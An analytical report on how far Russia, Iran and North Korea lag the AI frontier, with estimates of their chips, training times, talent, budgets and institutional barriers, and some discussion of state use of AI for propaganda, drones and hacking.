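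Recorded Future thinks AI has helped Iran most with propaganda in 2026. A group called Explosive Media makes videos that mock American leaders as Lego figures, and it takes about a day to make a two-minute video. The group says it is independent, but one of its representatives told the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer. In a separate campaign, 47 fake accounts attracted more than 40 million views with AI-generated scenes such as funerals of American soldiers. These views show that commercial tools are good enough to reach a large audience, but not that anyone changed their mind.

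Russia's most striking military use of AI also runs on small models. Ukrainian technicians who examined the V2U, a Russian attack drone, found no parts that would let an operator control it, but enough onboard computing power to recognise targets. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The software only has to recognise vehicles and terrain, and it has to fit inside a cheap aircraft that is destroyed when it hits its target. The weights of a leading language model would be far too big to run on it.

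AI has mostly sped up hacking work that people were already doing. Iranian groups use it to research targets, write code and compose believable messages in other languages. Investigators suspected one group of using AI partly because its malware contained emojis, which human programmers rarely include. The French security firm HarfangLab concluded that AI had helped the attackers in another campaign work quickly but had not made up for their shallow technical understanding. According to 38 North, North Korean job applicants paste the subtitles of their video interviews into a chatbot and read out its answers. They have also used fake faces and voices more often since the second half of 2025.

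Nevertheless, a stolen frontier model would probably make the most difference in hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000, which any of the three states can afford. But defenders have access to closed models that are six to seven months ahead at such tasks. A state that stole an unreleased model could remove that lead, at least until the laboratory released the model or built a better one.

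## Compute: the chips the three states have and the chips a frontier model takes

A spy agency can run a stolen model on a few dozen chips. Training a new frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and there is no public evidence that Russia, Iran or North Korea has that many in one place.

### How long a training run takes

Training a model consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. How long it takes depends on how many operations the model needs and how fast the chips get through them:

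training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term accounts for chips spending much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For example, a run might take 5×10^26 operations on H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second but running at 40% of that speed.

- With 10,000 chips, the cluster performs 4×10^18 operations a second. The run takes 1.25×10^8 seconds, or about four years.
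- With 200,000 chips, it performs 8×10^19 operations a second and finishes in about ten weeks.

Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 operations. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). The company's Colossus 1 data centre reached the computing power of 200,000 H100 chips in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so the best models of December 2026 may well have taken more, though laboratories now rarely publish the size of their runs. But Grok 4 seems to have got less out of its compute than its rivals did. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. So 5×10^26 is a fair figure for a very large run in 2025, and probably low for one today.

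The 40% assumption is generous. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pre-training on the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but moves data more slowly. At 20%, the run on 10,000 chips would take eight years.

A state with few chips can't make up for the shortage by training a model for four years, because it could finish sooner by starting later. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer who waits 16 months needs only a quarter as many operations, and the run takes one year instead of four. That developer finishes after two years and four months, 20 months before a rival who started at once. Epoch AI uses the same kind of reasoning to estimate how long a training run can usefully last.

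### Why experiments take more than the final run

The formula covers only the final training run, and most of a lab's research computing happens before it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training of models it released. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and 22.6% at MiniMax.

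The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Developers have to run many of the experiments at large scale, because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. They also want to find mistakes before starting a run that occupies a whole data centre for months. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a laboratory wants to be sure the algorithm is right before it bets on the large run.

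At these shares, developing a model takes four to ten times as much chip time as its final training run. With 10,000 H100s, developing a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take roughly 18 to 40 years.

A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip some experiments, since it knows what worked for them. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers three companies and the margins of error are wide.

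### Russia's chips

Before 2022 Russian companies could buy Nvidia's chips like anyone else. At the end of 2021 Yandex had three of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and Sber had two. The five machines contained about 4,600 of Nvidia's A100 chips and 1,200 older V100s. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so together the machines were equivalent to about 1,600 H100s.

Sber must have obtained more chips since then. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. GigaChat 4 has 41 billion active parameters and Sber planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which would take about 5×10^24 operations, a hundredth of Grok 4's total. Sber's two old supercomputers, equivalent to about 400 H100s, would have needed about a year for that run alone, and Sber was also developing other models and serving customers.

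The United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia in 2022, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan soon followed. The Wall Street Journal analysed United Nations trade data and found that Russia's imports of graphics processors (GPUs, the kind of chip that trains AI models) and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. The Journal, whose article To Vima republished, also found that China and Hong Kong's share of these imports rose from about 22% in 2021 to 92%.

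China has not made up for the lost suppliers. If both figures start from 2021, 22 of every 100 chips Russia imported that year came from China and Hong Kong. By 2024 Russia was importing only 16 chips for every 100 it had imported in 2021, about 15 of them from China and Hong Kong. Chinese deliveries had therefore fallen by about a third, and they made up nearly all of Russia's imports only because deliveries from other suppliers had almost stopped.

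But official trade data can miss a lot, because middlemen have an incentive to misdescribe what they ship and customs officers may record a chip inside a finished server as a computer. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's AI servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server of that model normally holds eight chips, either H100s or an AMD equivalent. If all the servers were full, this one company supplied about 8,900 chips, with several times the combined capacity of the five pre-war supercomputers.

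Russian manufacturers also build servers around banned chips. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes the Delta Sprut XL, which its maker presented in December 2025 as the country's most powerful AI platform. Its data sheet lists Intel processors and room for up to 20 Nvidia H200s. The company's founder admitted that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips" and said its own contribution was the server's design. The data sheet doesn't show how many servers the company has sold, and reaching 10,000 chips would take 500 fully equipped ones.

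The pre-war machines and the Indian shipments together come to about 10,500 H100-equivalents. That is a very rough minimum for Russia's total, which could be several times higher. Analysts told the Journal that Russians can buy chips through China or Central Asia, but Podorozhnyy, the former technology executive, said "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier because it is already under American sanctions and has less to fear from selling to Russia. But it has few chips to spare. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available in 2026 as Huawei does. Russian buyers also have to compete with Chinese companies, which want everything Huawei can make.

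Chips from makers other than Nvidia are already good enough for some work. The Russian IT company T1 ran more than 20 AI models on alternatives to Nvidia's chips and found no complete replacement, but some cost 2 to 2.5 times less to run at similar quality when answering questions about documents, according to Компьютерра's *Альтернативы NVIDIA уже выгоднее в отдельных ИИ-задачах, но не полная замена* (2026). These results are for inference. Training is harder to move to other chips because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and most of the software for that was written for Nvidia's.

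Russian developers blame hardware for their lag. Gref attributed his six-month gap with China to a lack of computing power. On 29 September 2026, Alexander Krainov of Yandex warned a security conference that unequal access to computing power would make Russia fall behind. Participants expected the gap to grow, according to BFM.ru. In *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem*, Ostrovsky (2026) calls scarce hardware the country's greatest weakness in AI.

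### The strikes on Russian data centres

Nine days after Krainov's warning, Ukrainian drones began hitting his company's data centres. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), an article from the science news site T-invariant, drones struck Sasovo on the night of 7–8 October, Kaluga the following night and Vladimir on 10–11 October. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, including Chervonenkis, the most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer in Russia. Vladimir housed the third, and Kaluga was Yandex's largest data centre.

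Four computing specialists told T-invariant they were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Yandex cools its machines with filtered outside air, so soot from a fire elsewhere in the building can reach the circuit boards. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit closely spaced contacts. The specialists thought cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips years.

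Yandex disagrees. On 26 October it said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has customers to reassure, while the specialists based their view on the design of the buildings. Nobody outside the company has shown which account is right. Even by Yandex's account the machines were out of use, since it described what they will do "once brought back online".

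The drones also hit Sber. The sites struck in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), and full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex permanently lost 3% of the affected cloud customer data. Sber still released GigaChat 4 in late November, though it had presumably done most of the training before the attacks.

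The strikes did little to change Russia's distance from the frontier, which was already enormous. Yandex's three supercomputers add up to about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Losing them would badly hurt Yandex's next model, because the company cannot easily order more, but even with them it could not have come close to training a model like Grok 4. The strikes may have a larger effect on future construction, because a cluster of 200,000 chips needs some 300 megawatts and a very large, recognisable site, which Russia would now have to defend from drones.

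### Iran and North Korea

Iran's government has promised a "GPU farm", a shared centre where researchers and companies could use AI chips, but there is no reliable public count of the chips it has or will have. The Simorgh supercomputer, which opened at a Tehran university in 2021, gives some idea of Iran's starting point. Its announced speed was 0.56 petaflops (0.56 × 10^15 operations a second), which ten or twenty H100s could match at the high-precision arithmetic scientists usually use to rate supercomputers.

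Iran could power a modest cluster of AI chips despite its frequent blackouts, since ten thousand H100s need about 16 megawatts. Getting the chips is harder, but Iran has spent decades buying embargoed electronics through traders in Dubai and elsewhere, and getting a few thousand chips this way seems possible. Iran would then have to protect them in a war that has already damaged its national AI platform.

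North Korea's known hardware, mostly from 2016 to 2018, is older still and includes Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. The RTX 2070, a typical card from 2018, has a tenth of an H100's memory and roughly a thirtieth of its speed. Matching 10,000 H100s would take about 300,000 of these cards, which also lack the fast connections that large training runs need.

A state that lacks chips can rent them by the hour from cloud companies over the internet. 38 North has warned that North Korean researchers could exploit this, and North Korea's IT workers already know how to pose as other people online. Denain and Wu assume that an H800 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, a hundred chips, enough to adapt an open-weight model for hacking, would cost about $110,000 to $220,000 for a month. North Korea could easily afford that, and a cloud company might not notice the rental.

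At the same prices, a run of 5×10^26 operations would cost about $500 million to $1 billion. In principle, the thieves who robbed Binance could pay for that with the $2.4 billion that nobody can freeze, but not for the experiments that come first. But very few companies have 200,000 chips to rent, and they negotiate such contracts over months with customers they know well. American sanctions also forbid American companies to deal with North Korea. A false identity that fools a recruiter would probably fail the credit check for a billion-dollar contract.

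### World totals and the chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies about 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that about 12 to 16 million were in operation at the time, since companies take a while to install the chips they buy.

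AI laboratories rent much of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives middle estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, about 1 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 at SpaceXAI. OpenAI had 386,000 a year earlier, so it added an average of about 3,700 a day, or the equivalent of Russia's documented stock every three days.

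The supply of AI chips has kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the American company Broadcom shipped enough of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s.

Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips. Nearly 300,000 of these come from indictments and press investigations, and the rest are an allowance for undetected smuggling. The detected count is fairly solid, but the allowance depends on how much smuggling one thinks investigators miss.

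Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The formula turns these stocks into training times. The table assumes a run of 5×10^26 operations at 40% of full speed.

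| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 8 days |
| Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025, middle estimate | 660,000 | 3 weeks |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, November 2026 | 81,000 | 6 months |
| Russia's documented chips | about 10,500 | nearly 4 years |
| Yandex's three supercomputers | about 1,200 | 33 years |

The real times would be longer, especially for the smuggled chips and Russia's, which are scattered among many owners who use them for other things. A training run needs chips that are close together and tightly connected. The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which describes a $6.4 billion site in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

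Smugglers have brought about sixty times as many chips into China as the public record shows for Russia, so export controls alone cannot explain why Russia has so few. Chinese buyers have more money than Russian ones. They also have two advantages that Russians lack. China's large server industry can test, repair and install chips without the manufacturer's help, and its heavy trade with South-East Asian countries where companies are legally building big data centres makes a diverted shipment easier to hide. Cost is another obstacle. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, 200,000 would cost $10 billion, before any smuggler's markup.

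### Whether copying can replace chips

A developer with too few chips can try to get more out of each one. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could close the gap that way, by inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the companies with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because one that doubles efficiency for both leaves the gap at tenfold.

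Better methods seem unlikely to make up for a shortage of chips. Scarcity encourages efficiency, and DeepSeek has developed several techniques that save compute. A laboratory with a small training run can also take risks that would be too expensive in a huge one. But testing ideas takes compute as well, and some of the best, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), save more compute in larger runs. OpenAI and Google, which both have large numbers of chips, produced many of the most important advances.

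Replication works better and can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's, R1, took 4×10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took about ten times as many.

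That comparison makes copying look a little better than it is, since the figure for o1 is speculative. The imitator also needs months to work out the method and train a model, while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders copy too, by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring researchers from smaller laboratories.

Distillation is the most promising of these routes. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers, and they did well on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

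| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B (student) | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On the MATH benchmark, distilled student models reached scores that would otherwise take hundreds of times more pre-training, or even more, but on GPQA the saving was only severalfold. Students seem to learn well-defined skills much more easily than broad knowledge, and the smallest ones lose a great deal of both.

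Broader evidence also suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output were enough, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

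Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully catch up by these methods, but doesn't rule it out. A laboratory can also keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers, so that others can't distil it.

The three states have a much larger gap to close. Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was more than a hundred times that of Russia's documented stock of chips. If distillation made every Russian chip five times as productive, the gap would still be more than twentyfold. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

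A shortage of chips also limits the use of stolen methods. A Russian developer with all of Anthropic's secrets would still have less than a hundredth of Anthropic's chips.

### Yesterday's frontier gets cheap

A state that is content to be late would need far less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then two years from now, training a model as good as Grok 4 will take an eighth as many operations. Ten thousand H100s could then finish the run in six months instead of four years.

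GPT-4, the best model in the world in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 operations to train. Ten thousand H100s could repeat that run in two months, even with no improvement in methods. The largest data centre of late 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

Running a model gets cheaper even faster than training one. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of answers of a fixed quality has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A capability that only a rich laboratory can afford to use widely this year may be within the budget of a North Korean hacking unit in a year or two. If other governments are worried about a fixed capability, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software, a shortage of chips will only delay these states.

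The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A state with a constant stock of chips can keep reaching capability levels the leaders have passed, but with a longer delay each time unless its methods improve faster than theirs.

Some near-frontier developers also use surprisingly little compute. At Denain and Wu's prices, the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year would rent between 5,000 and 11,000 chips around the clock, and Z.ai's $216 million would rent between 8,000 and 16,000. That is about as many as Russia is documented to have. In one respect the comparison overstates Russia's capacity, because each Chinese company controls its own computing budget, while Russia's chips are split among rival firms, universities and the state, which also need them to serve users. Even so, a lack of chips explains why Russia trails OpenAI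 much better than it explains why Russia trails Z.ai.

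## Talent, capital and institutions

Z.ai builds near-frontier models with about as many chips as are publicly documented in all of Russia, so Russia is probably held back by more than a shortage of chips. A laboratory also needs people who have trained large models before, funding, and a country where it makes sense to build a big company.

### What a laboratory needs besides mathematicians

Training runs on thousands of chips fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected failures, mostly hardware faults, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 200,000 would stop about every 15 minutes and a cluster of 1,000 about every two days. Engineers therefore write software that detects a failed chip, switches to a spare and resumes from the last saved copy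 of the model. A team that has only used small clusters has never needed most of this software.

Training can also go wrong when every machine is working. While Google was training PaLM, a language model it described in 2022, the model's error jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy saved roughly 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. They had no theory to derive this fix from. Google published it, but laboratories keep many later fixes to themselves, and some of the skill is tacit knowledge.

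Other specialists clean data, write the low-level code that keeps chips busy, or build the practice tasks and scoring systems for reinforcement learning. Experienced researchers also have to judge which results from small experiments will hold in a large training run. *消失的大国* (2026), a commentary by 心智观察所 on the Chinese news site ifeng, compares this work to building a high-speed railway, since a few scholars can write a paper about one but laying the track takes a whole industrial system. In 2012, by contrast, a laboratory of a dozen people could change the direction of AI, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors.

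People mostly learn these skills by working on large training runs, which require a large cluster. Sber's engineers have now worked on a run about a hundredth the size of Grok 4's. Nobody in Iran or North Korea has publicly shown experience with a run even that large.

### Russia's graduates and emigrants

Russia trains excellent programmers. Its universities won every world final of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for students, from 2012 to 2020. In June 2026 Gref said the country had all the intellectual resources it needed for its own technological development (TASS, 2026).

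Many of those graduates have left. Russian officials say at least 100,000 IT specialists emigrated in 2022 alone and have not returned, according to the Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. The Labour Ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030. The Kremlin hopes AI will help make up for the country's general labour shortage. The Moscow Times notes that the departure of skilled people has made that shortage worse.

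The only estimate specific to AI is much higher. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, told the Journal that 70 to 80% of Russia's most talented AI workers had left. The article doesn't explain how she reached this figure, which may be too high because emigrants are likely to know many other emigrants. Even half that loss would hurt Russian AI, because a laboratory can depend heavily on a few dozen people.

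Higher pay abroad gives Russian AI researchers who have left a reason not to return. According to the ifeng commentary, a top algorithm expert in Moscow earns perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while Silicon Valley pays several times as much in cash, plus company shares. In the commentary's account, Russia trains talented people, but the best of them spend their most productive years abroad.

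The damage from brain drain is hard to see in Russia's results so far. In *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War*, Bendett (2022) warned that sanctions and brain drain might hold back the high-tech economy for years. More recently, he told World Finance (*Russia's other AI war*) that Russia has a strong pool of mathematicians and engineers, and that hardware has been its weakness since the early Cold War. Sber has stayed roughly a year behind the frontier since 2024. Enough good people seem to have stayed to reproduce known methods, but it is harder to tell whether enough stayed to invent new ones, because they have too few chips to try.

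Not all the programmers who remain in Russia work on language models. *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI* (Buksha, 2025) says that Russia has put AI development on a war footing, focusing mainly on navigation and targeting software for drones. Programmers who teach drones to recognise bridges gain little experience of training models on thousands of chips.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran ranks 15th in the world for AI research publications, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*. That is far higher than its models would suggest. Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial uses of AI, told the newspaper that too little research makes it from the laboratory to the market. The article also cites reports that AI graduates are increasingly leaving Iran because too few employers there want them.

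Nobody seems to have counted these AI graduates, but there are older figures for Iranian scientists in general. Michael Finn of the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education found that about nine in ten Iranians who earned science or engineering doctorates in the United States in 2006 were still there five years later, compared with about two in three foreign graduates overall. Iran's universities are evidently good enough to get students into American doctoral programmes, but few of them return.

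North Korea's specialists, by contrast, cannot freely leave the country or meet foreign colleagues. In November 2016 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 2321, which requires member states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people sponsored by or representing North Korea. It exempts medical exchanges and allows other projects under certain conditions.

38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* searched a database of scientific papers for about 800 AI-related terms. It found 161 papers with North Korean authors from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160. China had about 860,000. The search missed North Korea's own journals, so it is a better measure of contact with the outside world than of skill.

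Cooperation continued after the resolution. Roughly 70 of the publications had Chinese co-authors, many from universities near the border. One North Korean researcher, Ryongho Jon, earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China and co-wrote a paper with a professor there on controlling electric motors with a neural network. That project may have begun before the ban. The work could have taught him a good deal about neural networks but very little about training one on thousands of chips.

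North Korea's schools identify talented children early through regional mathematics contests. In 2023, students from two Pyongyang universities took the top four places in a contest run by HackerEarth, an American company, and the winner got a perfect 800 points, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. A defector who graduated from one of those universities said that the country has the talent to develop generative AI but lacks international exchange, internet access and powerful hardware.

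Contest problems and hacking both reward a clever individual or small team, and both prepare people well for adapting an existing model. Someone who can break into a cryptocurrency exchange could probably learn to keep a large computing cluster running, but only by working with one for a few years.

### Whether AI can replace missing specialists

Current AI models can write and run the code for an experiment, interpret the results and propose the next experiment. A state that has lost its researchers can download such a model for free, so it may no longer need to persuade them to return.

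Running these artificial researchers would take few chips. At the speed in vLLM's test, each one would use the equivalent of one H200 and write about 16 words a second. A thousand of them working around the clock would need about 1,000 chips, roughly a tenth of Russia's documented stock. A more efficient installation would need fewer.

Experiments already take up most of the compute at leading laboratories, so a thousand extra researchers would have to wait for the same machines to test their ideas. How much they could achieve depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four leading AI developers. In one version of their model, research labour could readily replace compute. In another, which assumed that researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, it could hardly replace compute at all.

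The second version seems closer to the situation of a country trying to reach the frontier, because many of its experiments have to be large. The first may better fit a North Korean hacking unit, because adapting an open-weight model to a particular job takes only small experiments. In that work, an AI assistant could make up for several missing colleagues.

Using AI models as researchers also won't close a gap by itself if the leaders have better models. American laboratories can use their unreleased models and have more than a hundred times as many chips for testing the results. An open-weight model's training data presumably covers Google's remedy for PaLM, but it is unlikely to include what laboratories have learned since and never published. AI researchers would still help a country short of specialists relatively more than one with plenty.

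Russia could deprive itself of the help it gets from foreign models. Tigran Khudaverdyan, a member of Yandex's management board, warned in September 2026 that the country could fall "catastrophically" behind if it gave up open models, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service. He thought Russia had the skill to build its own models but should use foreign ones wherever they offered an advantage.

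### Russian, Iranian and American budgets

Russian AI companies attracted about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, according to the Journal. OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion that year.

The largest American technology companies spend far more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their expected capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to about $740 billion.

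Russian state funding does not make up the difference. The draft federal budget gives the state's main AI programme 8.7 billion roubles in 2027, 12.9 billion in 2028 and 13.6 billion in 2029, according to РИА Новости's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026). The three-year total is $417 million at the central bank's rate of 84.41 roubles to the dollar, which BFM.ru showed on 29 September.

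Buksha reports that the government planned in 2019 to spend 56.8 billion roubles on AI by 2024, and in 2023 planned only 24.6 billion up to 2030. The 2023 plan also cut expected funding from other sources from 160 billion to 14 billion. The new draft returns federal spending to about the yearly level of the 2019 plan, but prices have risen by more than half since 2019.

The government may increase the budget of its federal AI project by 60%, according to Ведомости's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026). That would bring the three-year total to about $670 million if the increase applied to the whole period. But the priority is getting Russian industries to use domestic models rather than training better ones. A wider programme for data and digital government could get more than 470 billion roubles over the same three years, according to CNews'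 *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026), though only a small part of that is for AI.

Iran's leaders once talked of investing $20 billion in AI. The National reports that they have set aside $115 million.

| Money | Amount | Time the four American companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funding for Russian AI companies, 2024 | $30 million | 21 minutes |
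| Iran's AI funding | $115 million | 82 minutes |
| Russia's federal AI programme, 2027–2029, draft | $417 million | 5 hours |
| Sber's planned AI investment, 2026 | $4.1 billion | 2 days |

Venture funding is a misleading measure of Russian capital, as the last row shows. Russia's biggest AI investor, Sber, is a state-controlled bank that doesn't need venture capitalists. Gref said in November 2025 that Sber planned to invest 350 billion roubles in AI in 2026, up from 150 billion in 2025, and that practically all of it would go to generative AI, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). He did not say what counts as an investment.

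The American totals are also misleading, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and all four companies build data centres for much more than training their own models. If Gref's figure is even roughly right, Sber is investing more than ten times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spend on research compute, and those two companies have come near the frontier.

Yet experts' estimate of GigaChat 4's development cost is less than 2% of the 2026 plan. Much of the rest presumably pays for hardware, staff, and adding AI to the bank's own services.

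Sber could not invest on the scale of the big American technology companies. It made a record profit of $22 billion in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026), which would cover about a tenth of Amazon's capital budget. The Russian state, which owns just over half of the bank, also relies on its dividends.

Russian companies also have a harder time raising money than American ones. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on their operations and investments in the third quarter of 2026 than they took in, but they can borrow or raise the difference. *From Russia, With Tokens*, an article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes Russian capital markets as underdeveloped, cut off from foreign money and exceptionally expensive. Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate to 21% in October 2024. At that rate, a company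 that borrowed the full cost of a data centre would owe about a fifth of that cost in interest every year, while its chips became outdated.

### What money buys under sanctions

North Korea has the most surprising amount of cash of the three states. The $2.4 billion left from the Binance theft is about half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and about 17 times what MiniMax spent in a year. In theory, that money could fund a respectable Chinese-style laboratory for a decade, but not a frontier one.

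North Korea's hackers cannot pay Nvidia in stolen cryptocurrency, so they must first convert it into ordinary money through brokers who take a cut and risk arrest. The government also needs that money for missiles and imports. What is left can buy what sanctioned buyers have always bought, such as a few servers through a front company or work from a freelancer who doesn't ask who is paying.

Iranian buyers pay about three times the world price for AI chips on the grey market, according to The National. Iran's $115 million would buy almost 4,000 H100s at a normal price of around $30,000 each, but only about 1,300 at three times that price.

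A shortage of chips has probably held Sber back more than high prices have. *From Russia, With Tokens* cites an anonymous expert connected with Sber who claimed that the bank obtained 9,000 GPUs in the first three years of the war. Microsoft got 500,000 in 2024 alone. At $30,000 each, Sber's GPUs would have cost $270 million, and the bank says it invested more than $1 billion in AI in 2024. Even at double the normal price, it could probably have paid for many more than it obtained.

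Technical support and skilled researchers are hard to buy at any price. A manufacturer won't send engineers to repair a smuggled cluster, and a researcher with an offer from California has little reason to accept one from Tehran. People who left Russia because of the war might not return while it continues, even for a higher salary.

### The milk and the cow

Aleksei Kiselev, an economist writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the deeper problem is political. In 2016 he helped organise a panel at the St Petersburg economic forum, where Gref asked whether Russia could compete with the West. Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, said no. According to Vechnaya Molodost's *Do you want milk without a cow*, he said Russians were good at inventing things but did not turn their inventions into successful products. Kiselev quotes him as saying "You want the milk without the cow",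 meaning that Russians wanted the technology without the kind of society that produces it.

Lasers are a good example of what Graham meant. Two Soviet physicists shared the 1964 Nobel Prize for the research behind lasers, but Russia never became a major producer. The Russian physicist Valentin Gapontsev founded IPG Photonics, one of the world's leading makers of industrial lasers, which has its headquarters in Massachusetts.

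Kiselev, following Graham, gives three reasons: weak property rights, no political competition and no independent courts. Founders put years of work into a company because they expect to keep a good share of what it earns. If a well-connected rival can take a successful firm and no judge will stop him, the safest choices are to stay small, sell early or leave. The country then loses the companies that would have grown largest, which are the ones that matter in AI.

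He offers these examples:

- **Nebius**, which Yandex's founder Arkady Volozh runs from the Netherlands, signed a contract in 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. The deal is worth at least $17.4 billion, about four times Sber's AI budget for 2026. Kiselev argues that a company in Russia could not have won it even without sanctions, because no global corporation wants Russian agencies to see its clients' data.
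- **Plata**, a digital bank founded by former employees of Russia's Tinkoff, is expanding quickly in Latin America.
- **VK**, which owns Russia's main social network, has lost more than 80% of its market value in five years despite state support and little competition.
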